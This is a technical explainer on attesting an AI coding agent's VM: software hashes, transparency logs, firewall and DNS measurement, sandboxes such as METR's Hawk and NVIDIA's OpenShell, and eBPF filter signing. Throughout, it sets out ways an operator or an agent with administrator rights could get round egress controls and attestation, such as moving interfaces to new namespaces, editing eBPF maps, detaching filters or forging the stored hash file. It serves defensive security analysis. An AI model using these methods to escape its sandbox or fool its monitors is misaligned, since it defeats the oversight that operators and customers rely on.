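### What the expected hash stands for

The customer now has a list of hashes and must decide whether to accept them. A hash only identifies a program, so how much the customer can learn about the program depends on what the developer has published, as Imamura explains.

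If the source code is public, the customer can compile it and hash the result. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools may record the time, directory names or the order in which they found the files. Developers make a build reproducible by fixing these details and the tool versions. Independent parties can then compile the code and publish their hashes, and a customer who trusts one of these parties needn't compile it. A compromised compiler remains a danger, since everyone who uses it will get the same hash for the same compromised program.

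If the developer publishes only the finished program, the customer can still compute its hash without relying on the developer. But working out what the program does takes much more effort than reading source code. If the developer publishes neither the program nor its source code, the customer learns only that something with the expected hash is running.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. The MITRE draft requires a signed one for each deployed artefact. The verifier has to check that every listed component is present in the stated version and that the IMA log shows no unlisted ones. Looking up the components in a vulnerability database is optional, which is strange, since that lookup would reveal a library with a known flaw. The comparison with the log also misses anything IMA doesn't record, which could include an unlisted Python library.

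#### Transparency logs and Private Cloud Compute

A developer could publish a clean version for auditors and approve a different one for a single customer. A transparency log, which is a public list that its operator should only add to, makes this hard to hide. The operator arranges the hashes of the entries in a tree, like the one in dm-verity but usually with two branches at each step, and signs the root hash. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes that anyone can use to recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

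A harmful release can still enter the log, but everyone can see that it exists. The log protects customers only if their software refuses unlogged releases and people examine the entries. Customers also have to compare root hashes with each other, or the log's operator could show them different logs.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's own device, is a large deployed example. Under the design announced in 2024, Apple adds the measurement of every software release to a transparency log, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement is in the log.

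In 2026 Apple extended the service beyond its own data centres to Google's cloud, working with Google and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps control of the software, that devices will trust only releases Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish all binaries for inspection. Apple also warned that the servers at Google would gain full protections only gradually, during a preview over the summer. In September Apple announced that the service would also process photographs so that viewers can trust they are genuine. Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026) quotes Apple's assurance that experts "can examine the software that does the work".

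Outsiders examine the published software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company was awarded $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Such a flaw lets an attacker use a manipulated file name to reach files outside the intended directory. The discovery supports publishing the software, but it also means that a server could run an approved release, send genuine evidence, and still be vulnerable.

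#### Proprietary agents

Many operators will not publish their agent in any form, which leaves their customers with an unexplained hash. Imamura proposes that the developer send the private source code to two programs, each running in a TEE. The first compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source hash to the hash of the finished program, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues. The second runs automated audits and signs a statement linking the same source hash to the results. The customer checks that both statements refer to the same source and build settings, and that the finished program's hash matches the one in the running agent's evidence.

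The two TEE programs must be public, or the customer would have the same problem with their hashes. Imamura built a prototype of the audit step that runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes. A clean result is modest evidence about an agent. The developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

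### Who may set the reference values

In practice, several parties supply the reference values, and some of them have reason to make the list of approved values more permissive. An operator's employee who has permission to deploy software could add the hash of a modified kernel to that list, and evidence from a machine running that kernel would then match.

The MITRE draft addresses this with a "composite baseline". The platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the tenant (here the operator) sets those for its own containers. If the two conflict, the vendor's value takes precedence. The verifier must be able to tell which party set each value, for example by requiring each party to sign with its own key. A dishonest employee of the operator can still approve a harmful agent, but cannot approve a kernel that hides what the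 agent does.

The scheme requires the vendor and the tenant to be different parties. If the coding agent's operator builds its own VM image, the operator supplies both sets of values, and the customer gains nothing from the separation. The customer would then need an image from someone else, or a reproducible build of the operator's image.

### Updates and old versions

Security updates make all these lists longer. During an update some machines run the new version and others the old one, so the verifier has to accept both. Suppose that the kernel, the boot image, the root file system and the agent's container each have three accepted versions. A verifier that compares one final register value needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 reference values. If it replays the log and checks each entry separately, it needs only 12, but it will also accept combinations that nobody has tested. Kernel modules make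 the first method even less practical, because they may load in a different order each time. *PRA-TLS* warns that two machines with the same software can therefore end up with different register values.

When a researcher finds a flaw in version 1.4 of the agent, that version's hash and the developer's signature remain valid. An operator who wants to exploit the flaw can start the old version and will pass every check until the verifier withdraws the reference value. A bill of materials helps identify which values to withdraw because it lists the components in each image.

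Withdrawing an expected hash value too early shuts out legitimate machines that have not updated, while withdrawing it too late gives attackers more time. The withdrawal also has to reach every verifier. Microsoft points out that systems at disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation, and recommends that access to sensitive material expire unless fresh evidence matches the approved state. An auditor may later need to know which values a verifier accepted on a given day. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a design that keeps this history in a tamper-resistant log.

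If a machine using IMA ran version 1.4 of a program and then updated to 1.5 without restarting, the old hash is still in its log. A verifier that has withdrawn that hash will reject the machine, although it is up to date. A verifier that makes an exception for old entries will miss an attacker who puts version 1.4 back, since Wang found that running it again adds nothing to the log. Restarting the machine after each security update avoids both problems, because the log starts afresh. With a read-only root file system, the operator has to restart anyway to update any program stored there, since the update arrives as a new image with a new root hash.

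## Hashing firewall rules, egress allowlists and network settings

The coding agent's operator also told the customer that the agent can reach only two destinations. Hashes of the agent's software do not settle this, because the answer depends on firewall rules, routes and proxy settings, which an administrator can change while the VM runs. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, point out that a confidential VM's attestation report typically leaves out firewall rules that system services apply after startup. It also misses later changes to the network policies of a Kubernetes cluster. Somebody has to measure this state separately, and there is a lot of it:

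- Packet-filter rules. Linux has two systems for these, nftables and the older iptables, which keeps separate rules for IPv6.
- Routes, which determine the interface and the next machine for each packet.
- Network interfaces and network namespaces. A namespace is a separate set of interfaces, routes and firewall rules within one kernel, and each container usually has its own.
- DNS settings, including the address of the DNS server and any local file of host names.
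- The proxy's allowlist.
- Kubernetes network policies, which limit the connections of each pod.
- Cloud security groups, which are firewall rules that the cloud provider applies outside the VM, and the cloud's own routes.

(An eBPF program can also keep rules in its own tables, which need a separate method.)

If the hash covers only the firewall rules, a process with administrator rights can easily bypass them without changing the hash. The process can create a new network namespace and move the VM's network interface there. The approved rules stay in the old namespace, but packets now leave through the new one, which has no rules. A hash that also covered the list of interfaces would change.

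### From loaded rules to a register

The kernel keeps its firewall rules in memory, so the measuring program first has to turn them into a string of bytes:

1. Read the current rules from the kernel. For nftables, the command "nft list ruleset" prints them.
2. Remove details that change while the policy stays the same, such as packet counters, timestamps and handles (the numbers that identify individual rules).
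3. Write the rest in a canonical form, meaning a fixed order and encoding, so that the same configuration always produces the same bytes.
4. Hash the result.
5. Extend a measurement register with the hash and add an entry to the log.

The coding agent's VM might hold these rules:

```
table inet egress {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority filter; policy drop;
    oifname "lo" accept                                   # handle 2
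    ct state established accept                           # handle 3
    ip daddr 203.0.113.10 tcp dport 443
        counter packets 812 bytes 48720 accept            # handle 4
    ip daddr 198.51.100.20 tcp dport 443
        counter packets 95 bytes 5700 accept              # handle 5
  }
}
```

The policy on the third line drops every outgoing packet that no rule accepts. The first rule accepts traffic that stays inside the VM, and the second accepts packets on existing connections, including the one the customer opened. The last two rules allow new HTTPS connections to the model provider and the package mirror.

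Each new connection to the model provider raises a counter, so a hash of this listing would be out of date after one request. Without the counters and handles, a canonical form in JSON could look like this (the line breaks are only for display):

```
{"chains":[{"hook":"output","name":"output","policy":"drop",
"priority":0,"rules":["oifname lo accept",
"ct state established accept",
"ip daddr 203.0.113.10 tcp dport 443 accept",
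"ip daddr 198.51.100.20 tcp dport 443 accept"],
"type":"filter"}],"family":"inet","table":"egress"}
```

The measuring program must not remove too much before hashing. Netfilter's *Man page of NFT* (2023), the official manual for nftables, lists one option that omits counters and another that omits the contents of sets. Many operators would keep their allowed addresses in a named set and refer to it in a single rule. If the program omitted the set's contents, the hash would stay the same whichever addresses the set contained. The manual also describes a "dormant" flag, which leaves a table in place but stops the kernel from applying its rules. A program that discarded this flag would produce the same hash for a working firewall and a disabled one.

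The result also depends on the tool's version. Starr (2021), in *Bug#994273*, reported that after an upgrade of Debian Linux, the option for omitting counters no longer omitted them. A few weeks later, Sowden (2021), in *[nft PATCH] rule*, proposed changing what the same option prints for named counters, which until then had appeared with made-up zeros. The tool can also produce JSON, but Arch Linux's *LIBNFTABLES-JSON(5)* shows that this output begins with the tool's version number, so hashing it unedited would give a new hash after every upgrade of the tool. Whoever computes the reference value should therefore use the same version of the measuring software as the VM. The hash of the VM's image can confirm which version the VM uses.

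### Rules in a different order

If the operator reinstalls the rules with the last two swapped, the hash changes completely, but the firewall still accepts the same traffic because no packet is addressed to both destinations. All four rules accept packets, so they have the same effect in any of their 24 possible orders, but each order has a different hash.

Sorting the rules before hashing them is unsafe because their order can change what the firewall allows. Suppose the operator adds a rule that drops everything to 203.0.113.0/24, a range that includes the model provider's address. The agent can connect to the model only if this rule comes after the one that allows the provider's address, but sorting would give both versions the same hash. The measuring program can safely sort the addresses within a set, because their order has no effect, but it has to keep the rules in their original order.

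A better approach is for the VM to send the canonical text along with the signed evidence. The verifier hashes the text, replays the log to confirm that the hash is in the register, and then examines the rules. For the coding agent, it would check whether any combination of rules lets a new connection reach a third address. This resembles semantic remote attestation. *Attestation is All You Need* credits that idea to Haldar and colleagues and describes it as attesting higher-level properties instead of only measuring code. The customer has to trust the program that analyses the rules, but can run it on its own laptop.

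*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that also attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do.

### A switch that measures its own configuration

In the master's thesis *Network Path Attestation* (Politecnico di Torino, 2025), Torrisi built and tested this kind of measurement for network switches. Torrisi aimed to let sensitive traffic pass only through devices with an approved configuration. The test switch was a virtual machine running SONiC, an open-source, Linux-based operating system for switches, and Keylime was the verifier.

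Torrisi's program reads six kinds of settings from the kernel: interfaces, IP addresses, routes, the rules for choosing between routing tables, VLANs (virtual networks that share the same cables) and tunnels. It also collects the iptables rules for IPv4 and IPv6. The design covers nftables too, but the collection code in the thesis's appendix does not. The program does not collect DNS settings.

The program then removes traffic counters, timestamps, the up or down status of links, interface numbers that vary between restarts, and randomly generated hardware addresses. It also leaves out the neighbour table, which matches IP addresses to hardware addresses on the local network. This is understandable because most entries come and go by themselves, but an administrator can add a permanent entry that sends packets to a different machine without changing the hash.

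The program converts what remains to JSON with its keys in alphabetical order and computes the SHA-256 hash. It waits two minutes after startup for the network to settle and then measures every ten seconds, but it extends PCR 12 only if the hash differs from the previous one. Extending PCR 12 after every measurement would change the register every ten seconds, and the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

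This choice has an awkward consequence. Let A be the hash of the approved configuration and B the hash after an administrator adds a route by mistake. If the administrator then removes the route, the register goes through three values:

r1 = H(0 || A)

r2 = H(r1 || B)

r3 = H(r2 || A)

The configuration is back to normal, but r3 differs from r1, so the switch still fails the check. This helps the customer, because a temporary change leaves a trace until the next restart, but the administrator has to restart the switch or approve a new value for an old configuration. Torrisi suggests that the verifier could accept several reference values if a switch has several valid configurations. If the switch moves between those configurations, this works only if the verifier replays a log.

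Extending the register only after a change also has a security weakness. The program keeps the previous hash in an ordinary file. Someone with administrator rights could change a firewall rule, compute the new hash, and write it into that file before the next measurement. The program would find no difference and not extend PCR 12, and the switch would continue to pass. An attacker with those rights could also stop the program. A safer design would extend the register at every measurement, so that missing entries would show up in the log, but at ten-second intervals this would add 8,640 entries a day.

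In the main functional test, the unchanged switch passed. Torrisi then ran a script that added VLANs, tunnels and routes, and the verifier marked the switch as untrusted at its next check. The verifier also downloaded the full configuration, compared it with the last approved one, and reported 7 new addresses, 21 new routes, 7 new tunnels, 3 new VLANs and one modified interface. This list is much more helpful to an administrator than a hash mismatch alone. However, the configuration travels over unencrypted HTTP, so an attacker could falsify the list. The verifier uses the configuration only to explain a failure, and the TPM protects the mismatch itself.

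The test shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect attacks, because any change to a measured setting changes the hash. False alarms are probably the harder problem in practice, and Torrisi did not run a long trial to see whether an overlooked detail would change the hash of a correctly configured switch.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. Measuring 82.5 KB of configuration took 363 milliseconds. Torrisi then added roughly 2,000 routes and 1,500 firewall rules, which increased the configuration to 1,088 KB and the measurement time to 1,059 milliseconds. Each additional kilobyte therefore took about 0.7 milliseconds. A round of attestation took 1,455 milliseconds on average without the network configuration, 1,699 with 61.5 KB of it and 1,898 with 134 KB. These figures come from an emulated TPM, so a physical chip could be slower or faster.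 The coding agent's VM has four firewall rules, and sending their full text to the verifier would add almost no overhead.

### Host names and DNS

The measurement also has to include the local file that the coding agent's proxy uses to look up the addresses of its two allowed host names. But commercial services change their addresses, and each change would require a new file, new firewall rules and new reference values.

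Suppose the operator removes the file. The proxy now looks up names through ordinary DNS, and the packet filter allows HTTPS connections to any address. The VM measures the allowlist, the firewall rules and the address of its DNS server. The operator then changes the package mirror's DNS record from 198.51.100.20 to 192.0.2.77. The record is stored on a DNS server outside the VM, so every hash stays the same, but the agent's requests to the mirror now go to another machine.

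HTTPS offers some protection, because a client normally checks that the server has a certificate for the requested name. An outsider who tampers with DNS usually cannot get one. The operator can, because it owns the mirror's domain, and the new machine will pass the check. The model provider's name is safer in this respect, since the operator does not control that domain. (Fixed addresses don't solve everything either, because the operator can still misuse an allowed destination.)

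Some agent sandboxes restrict DNS in other ways. Coproduct's *Hardening Checklist (Demo Readiness)*, for a small open-source sandbox, describes a DNS service that answers only for approved names and fixes their addresses in advance. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, looks up the name outside the sandbox after its policy has allowed the connection, and then checks the address. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell always refuses addresses that lead back to the machine itself or to the cloud's metadata service, which can hand out credentials, and refuses other private addresses unless the policy permits them. This stops an attacker from pointing an approved name at an internal server, but OpenShell would still allow the connection if the name pointed to a new public address.

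### The policy file, the loaded rules and the path of a packet

An operator who says it has attested "the firewall configuration" could mean the rules file, the rules in the kernel, or everything that happens to an outbound packet. These can differ, and a hash of one is weak evidence about the others.

The policy file is the easiest to hash, but a match does not show that the rules loaded or are still in place, as with the firewall script in a dstack deployment file. With OpenShell, an operator can approve a new destination while the sandbox is running. According to NVIDIA, the approval becomes part of the sandbox's policy and survives restarts until someone destroys the sandbox. A hash of the original policy file would not cover that approval.

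The rules in the kernel are better evidence, because they show that loading succeeded. But the verifier cannot compare their hash directly with the file's, because an nftables file can contain comments, variables and references to other files, which do not appear in the same form when the tool reads the rules back. The usual way to get a reference value is to load the file on a trusted machine and measure the result, as Torrisi did with a switch in a known good state.

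Even the loaded rules may not determine what happens to a packet. Packets from a container enter the VM's main namespace through a virtual interface, where tc, Linux's separate traffic-control system, can redirect them straight out through another interface. According to Netfilter, its rules do not apply to packets redirected this way. There is a similar gap on physical switches running SONiC, which copies routes from software into a specialised chip that forwards the traffic. Torrisi's program reads the routes from the Linux kernel, so the hash would still match if the copy went wrong.

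Kubernetes network policies are another example. A policy is stored in the cluster, but a network plugin has to enforce it, and NVIDIA tells operators to check that their plugin does. If the plugin ignored network policies, the hash of the approved policy would still match, but the policy would not block any connections.

OpenShell also has rules about individual web requests, for example to let an agent read from a service but not delete anything. These rules run in audit mode unless the operator explicitly turns on enforcement. In audit mode, the proxy logs a forbidden request but still forwards it. A canonical form should therefore include the mode even when the policy file omits it, or a reader could assume that the rules block requests when they only log them.

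### Enforcement outside the TEE

If the coding agent breaks out of its sandbox and gains administrator rights, it can rewrite the firewall rules in its own VM. Operators can prevent this by enforcing the policy somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as on the host or in the cloud network. But the VM's own evidence does not cover rules enforced there, so the rules that best withstand a hostile agent can be the hardest for the customer to check.

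| Where the rules apply | Example | Who can read the rules in force | What the customer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest VM | The four nftables rules | Administrator software in the VM | The VM's attestation report and log |
| Host | A filter or relay on the physical machine | The host's administrator | Separate evidence from the host, such as a TPM quote |
| Proxy on another machine | An allowlist of host names | That machine's administrator | Evidence from a TPM or TEE in that machine |
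| Cloud network | Security groups, routes and gateways | The cloud provider, and the operator through the provider's console | A statement signed by the cloud provider |

Coproduct puts the firewall on the host, which checks for changes to the rules and blocks the agent if it finds any. This protects the operator from the agent. A customer who doesn't trust the operator would still need evidence that the host runs this check.

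#### AWS Nitro Enclaves

AWS's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE, have no network interface. Each enclave is an isolated virtual machine attached to an ordinary cloud server, called the parent instance. AWS's *Getting started* guide explains that the enclave and its parent can communicate only through vsock, a type of connection between a virtual machine and its host. To use an outside service, the enclave needs a program on the parent to forward its traffic. For AWS's key management service, *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes a ready-made proxy that uses the parent's network connection.

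An agent in the enclave has no direct way to reach the internet, which a customer might find reassuring, but the egress policy now depends on what the parent forwards. In a sample set-up from *enclave extras*, a third-party guide, the operator adds destinations by editing a file on the parent.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for an enclave:

- PCR0: the enclave's image file
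- PCR1: the kernel and startup files
- PCR2: the application
- PCR3: the parent's IAM role, which determines what the parent may do in the operator's AWS account
- PCR4: the parent's instance ID
- PCR8: the certificate that signed the image

None of them covers the parent's proxy, firewall rules or routes, so the operator can add a destination to the proxy's list without changing any measurement. PCR3 has the same limitation as a hash of a DNS name. It covers only the role's name, so the operator can give the role more permissions without changing the value.

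One remedy is to put the allowlist inside the enclave. A measured program there would open encrypted connections only to approved hosts and check their certificates, so the parent would carry data it cannot read. This works as long as the agent cannot bypass that program. An agent that took control of the enclave's kernel could send unencrypted data to the parent over vsock, and a dishonest operator could forward it anywhere.

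The operator could also provide evidence about the parent. An ordinary AWS server can have a virtual TPM, which produces the signed document described in AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. Software on the parent could extend a TPM register with the hash of the proxy's settings. The customer would check both the parent's document and the enclave's, and use the enclave's PCR4 to confirm that it belongs to that parent. The customer would still have to trust the parent's software, which the operator administers, to measure the settings correctly.

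#### METR's Hawk

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs agents in its evaluations with a system called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes in detail how a real agent sandbox controls its network.

Hawk separates the program that calls the model from the sandbox where the agent's commands run. The sandbox never receives the model's API key, and by default it can reach only the cluster's DNS service and other containers in the same task. A task's author describes any further network access in a configuration file, and Hawk translates the description into policies for Cilium, its Kubernetes cluster's network plugin.

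The strictest arrangements put the controls outside the sandbox. In one of them, the sandbox is a VM without a network card. A relay in the VM passes each connection to a proxy on the physical machine, which checks the host name and refuses any host whose address is not public. When the agent looks up a name, the physical machine returns a placeholder, so the VM never receives the real address. A cluster-wide policy also blocks access to the internal network and the cloud's metadata service. All remaining traffic leaves through one gateway, which uses the same public address for every sandbox.

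A hash of the firewall rules inside such a VM would be almost useless to an outsider, because the important rules are outside the VM. The outsider would need measurements of the Cilium policies, the proxy and its list of hosts, and the software on the physical machine.

Hawk's configuration files are not a reliable substitute. If an evaluation's file has no isolation setting, Hawk normally applies its standard level, but an administrator can make the strict level the default for an installation. The same file, with the same hash, can therefore give an agent different network access on two installations. Hawk's sandbox settings also include a field for allowed domains, but this field is empty when the sandbox uses Hawk's own egress proxy. The list is then in a separate proxy policy, so it could change without changing the hash of the sandbox settings.

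METR advises users to inspect the generated settings before a sensitive run, and notes that Hawk does not yet automatically test whether an agent could escape. Such a test would attempt connections to forbidden destinations from inside the sandbox. It would check the whole path, including parts that nobody can measure, but only for the destinations it tried.

### Rules tied to the calling program

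The coding agent's allowlist applies to every program that uses the proxy. OpenShell can be more selective, because each rule also names the programs that may use it. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the guide to a product built on OpenShell, gives the example of a rule that lets only /usr/bin/git connect to github.com. If the agent writes a Python script to upload files there, OpenShell refuses the connection.

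When a process opens a connection, OpenShell gets the path of the file it is running from the kernel, since a process can give itself a false name, and also identifies the programs that started the process. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each file and stores the first hash it computes for each path. If somebody later replaces /usr/bin/git, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell denies the connection. Restarting the sandbox's runtime clears the stored hashes so that an operator can install a new version.

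This approach is known as trust on first use. It assumes that the right program was at that path when OpenShell first hashed it, and OpenShell does not compare the first hash with a reference value. If the sandbox's image came with a malicious version of git, OpenShell would store its hash and later reject the genuine program because the hashes didn't match.

The risk depends on who can write to the directory. By default, OpenShell makes /usr read-only for the agent, so the agent cannot replace git before its first use. But a rule can also cover a whole directory. If the agent can write to it, the agent can save a program there under a new name, and OpenShell will accept whatever hash the program has. A restart carries a similar risk, because OpenShell will then accept the new hash of a file that changed beforehand.

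Two further details weaken the link between a hash and what a program does. A rule can allow a connection because one of the programs that started the process is on the list, so listing the agent's launcher would admit nearly everything the agent runs. And if the list includes the Python interpreter, every script it runs has the same identity, as in IMA's log.

The customer can remove most of the uncertainty about first use by checking the sandbox's image digest. If the approved image contains a known version of git in a directory that the agent cannot change, the first hash will be that version's hash. Without this check, a matching hash shows only that the program is the same one OpenShell hashed when first applying the rule.

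## Hashing the kernel programs that enforce the policy

The coding agent's VM relies on an eBPF program to block every connection from the sandbox except those to the egress proxy. The customer can judge the VM's firewall rules from a listing because they are data that fixed kernel code interprets, but an eBPF program is itself code. The customer wants evidence that the program is running and blocks the connections it should. A hash of the program is only part of that evidence, because operators usually keep the allowed addresses in a separate table.

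### From source code to a running filter

A simple version of the coding agent's filter could look like this in C:

```c
struct dest { __u32 addr; __u32 port; };

struct {
  __uint(type, BPF_MAP_TYPE_HASH);
  __uint(max_entries, 64);
  __type(key, struct dest);
  __type(value, __u8);
} allowed SEC(".maps");

SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int filter(struct bpf_sock_addr *ctx) {
  struct dest d = { ctx->user_ip4, ctx->user_port };
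  return bpf_map_lookup_elem(&allowed, &d) ? 1 : 0;
}
```

The function runs whenever a process in the sandbox tries to open an IPv4 connection. It looks up the destination's address and port in a table named "allowed" and returns 1 to permit the connection or 0 to refuse it. The table is a map, a data structure in kernel memory that eBPF programs share with ordinary software. The operator's management software writes a single entry to the table, the proxy's address and port.

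The source code becomes a running filter in five steps:

1. Compile: a compiler turns the C code into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual processor, and saves it in an object file.
2. Load: a library, usually libbpf, creates the maps, adapts the bytecode to the machine, and passes it to the kernel.
3. Verify: the kernel's verifier examines the paths through the program and rejects it if, for example, it could read forbidden memory or run forever.
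4. Translate: the kernel turns the bytecode into machine code for the processor.
5. Attach: the management software connects the program to a hook, a point in the kernel where it will run. Here the hook handles new IPv4 connections from the sandbox's control group, which is the kernel's name for a set of processes that it manages together.

The second step complicates hashing because the kernel receives different bytes from those the developer compiled. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains that libbpf writes the number of each map into the instructions, and this number differs on every run. Libbpf may also adjust the program to match how the running kernel arranges its data.

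| Input to the hash | What the hash covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | The text that an auditor reads | The compiler and its settings also affect the bytecode |
| Object file | The compiled bytecode and the layout of the maps | Does not show that anyone loaded the program |
| Instructions at loading | The program that the verifier checks | Can differ between kernel versions |
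| Machine code | The instructions that the processor runs | Contains memory addresses that usually change at each restart |

None of these hashes covers the entries that the management software later puts in the map, or the hook it attaches the program to.

### The kernel's program tag

The kernel also computes its own hash when it loads a program. It first sets the map numbers to zero, so the same instructions produce the same hash each time. Administrators see a shortened, 64-bit version called the tag.

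Until 2025 the kernel used SHA-1 for this, which has known collisions. Singh (2025), in *bpf*, replaced it with SHA-256. The kernel now stores the full 256-bit hash for its own checks but still displays the 64-bit tag, which Singh describes as a "possibly colliding" identifier for non-security purposes.

A tag is too short to serve as a measurement. Finding two programs with the same 64-bit tag takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) hash computations, which a laptop can do in minutes. An operator could write a strict filter and one that allows everything, then vary an unused constant in each until the two tags matched.

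The full hash is harder to obtain. *Signed BPF programs*, Singh's description of a set of kernel patches, says that returning a program's full SHA-256 hash to ordinary software would be a trivial extension, so the patches did not yet do this. Measurement software can avoid the problem by acting as the program's loader and hashing the instructions as it loads them.

### The same program with a different allowlist

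Suppose a process with administrator rights adds the model provider's address, 203.0.113.10, to the map. The sandbox can then connect to that address without going through the proxy, which checks host names. The packet filter doesn't stop this traffic because it already allows the address. If other websites share that address, as is common with large hosting services, the agent may be able to reach them too.

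The filter's instructions have not changed, so its hash, tag and machine code stay the same. A verifier that checks only the program will accept the VM with the wider policy.

Developers separate the program from its data because management software can change a map entry almost instantly, whereas changing the program means recompiling and reloading it. Even the kernel documentation's example of a strict policy, a program that refuses unsigned eBPF programs, keeps its list of trusted keys in a map.

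The customer therefore also needs a hash of the map's contents. *Signed BPF programs* added a way to request one from the kernel, but only for array maps, which store their entries in numbered slots. The coding agent's map is a hash map, which finds entries by a key such as an address. (The "hash" in the name is not a cryptographic hash.) For a hash map, the measuring software has to read the entries, sort them by key and hash the result. Sorting is safe here, as it is for the addresses in a firewall set.

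Another process could change the map while the measuring software reads it, so the hash might describe a set of entries that never existed at one moment. Freezing the map first prevents this, because the kernel then rejects writes from ordinary software. An eBPF program may still be able to write to a frozen map, so the customer also has to know which eBPF programs use the map.

For the coding agent, the operator could more simply write the proxy's address into the program's instructions, since the filter allows only one destination and it rarely changes. Any change to the policy would then change the program's hash. Hard-coding addresses would be a nuisance for a filter with hundreds of destinations that change every day.

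### What a signature adds

Linux has supported signatures on eBPF programs since version 6.18 (Alden, 2025, *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*). A signature made when the developer compiles a program would normally fail because libbpf changes the program's bytes before the kernel receives them. Singh solved this by signing a small eBPF program, called the loader, that installs the developer's programs.

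The developer puts the real programs, descriptions of their maps and the initial values into an array map, known as the metadata map. The signature covers

loader instructions || metadata map contents

The loader and the metadata map are the same on every machine. Once the kernel has checked the signature, the loader runs, adapts the real programs to the machine and installs them. The kernel accepts the metadata map only if it is frozen and exclusive. An exclusive map can be used only by a program with a particular SHA-256 hash. These conditions prevent other software from changing the map's contents between the check and the installation.

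In Singh's original design, the signature covered only the loader's instructions, which contained a hash of the metadata map, and the loader compared the map with that hash when it ran. James Bottomley, a kernel developer, objected that Linux's security modules, the kernel components that can forbid operations, had to approve the loader before it made this comparison. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose extracted files need no signatures once somebody has checked the signature on the archive.

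Boscaccy (2025), in *security*, proposed a separate security module called Hornet that would check the map hashes inside the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters Linux, rejected it in a message that Moore (2026) quotes in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*. Torvalds (2026) said in the same discussion that he could not judge between the two methods and had to follow the maintainers' opinions. A month later, Borkmann (2026), in *bpf*, changed the original scheme so that the kernel checks the map's contents itself before the security modules decide. This addresses Bottomley's objection, although developers have to regenerate signed loaders made with older tools.

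According to the documentation, a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". For the customer, it has further limits:

- The kernel still loads unsigned programs unless a security module forbids it.
- The signature does not cover entries that management software adds after the loader has finished. The coding agent's allowlist consists entirely of such entries.
- The kernel records the result of the check in its own memory, and the attestation report does not include it.

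An operator could close the first and third gaps with a VM image that contains an auditor's public key and a rule that the kernel must refuse unsigned programs. The customer could then learn from the launch measurement which rule the kernel started with. The rule doesn't restrict an operator who holds the signing key. An old program with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, as old releases of the agent do.

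### Hooks, order and mode

A program with the right instructions and the right map still does nothing if it is attached to the wrong hook. Each change in this table gives the sandbox more access to the network:

| Change by an administrator process | Program's hash | Map's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the filter with one that always returns 1 | Changes | Same |
| Adds an address to the map | Same | Changes |
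| Detaches the filter but leaves it loaded | Same | Same |
| Moves the agent to another control group | Same | Same |
| Adds a second program that rewrites destinations | Same | Same |

The choice of hook also limits which traffic the filter can check. The example handles only IPv4 connections. IPv6 connections use a different hook, and UDP packets sent without opening a connection use another. Unless the operator also attaches filters to those hooks, this traffic never reaches the program.

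Several programs can share a hook, and the order in which they run can affect what gets through. On the connection hook, the kernel permits a connection only if every program returns 1, but a program may also rewrite the destination. If the rewriting program runs after the filter, the filter checks the proxy's address and allows it, and the connection then goes elsewhere. If the rewriting program ran first, the filter would check the new destination and block it. On Linux's traffic control hooks, a program can accept a packet outright, so later programs never run. An eBPF program can also jump to other programs listed in a map, so changing the map's contents can change which code runs.

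Many filters also have a monitoring mode, like OpenShell's audit mode, that records violations but lets the traffic through. If the operator keeps this setting in a second map, the program and the allowlist have the same hashes whether the filter blocks violations or only records them.

A useful measurement must therefore list every hook that affects the sandbox's traffic, the programs on each hook in order, their SHA-256 hashes, the maps they read, the mode, and the control group of each agent process. The measuring software can put this list into a canonical form, as it does with firewall rules, and send the text with the evidence.

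*Perimeter Bond*, a design by the vendor TheHiveryIQ, covers some of this state with a signed manifest that contains the hash of the compiled eBPF program, a list of allowed destinations with its own hash, and the enforcement mode. Each time the agent tries to open a connection, the system hashes the running program again and signs a record containing that hash, the destination and the decision. A reader of these records could notice if the operator had replaced the program during a task.

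TheHiveryIQ filed a provisional patent application in July 2026 and reports that the cryptographic code passes all 37 of its basic tests, but it has not yet connected the system to a live eBPF filter. Doing so may be difficult because libbpf changes the program, so a simple hash of the running version can differ from the hash of the compiled one. The sample record for each connection also has no hash of the allowlist in force. A wider allowlist would therefore appear in the records only when the agent made a permitted connection to a destination missing from the manifest.

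The design also assumes that the hashing code is intact. TheHiveryIQ acknowledges that the design does not address an attacker who gains administrator rights and rewrites that code. An operator has these rights on its own machine, so the customer would also have to check the launch measurement of the image containing the hashing code.

### Restricting who can change the programs

Repeated hashing would matter less if only one approved process could change the eBPF programs and maps. Galanou and colleagues built a system along these lines for confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP. It attaches eBPF programs to Linux Security Module hooks to record what happens after startup and to protect the records.

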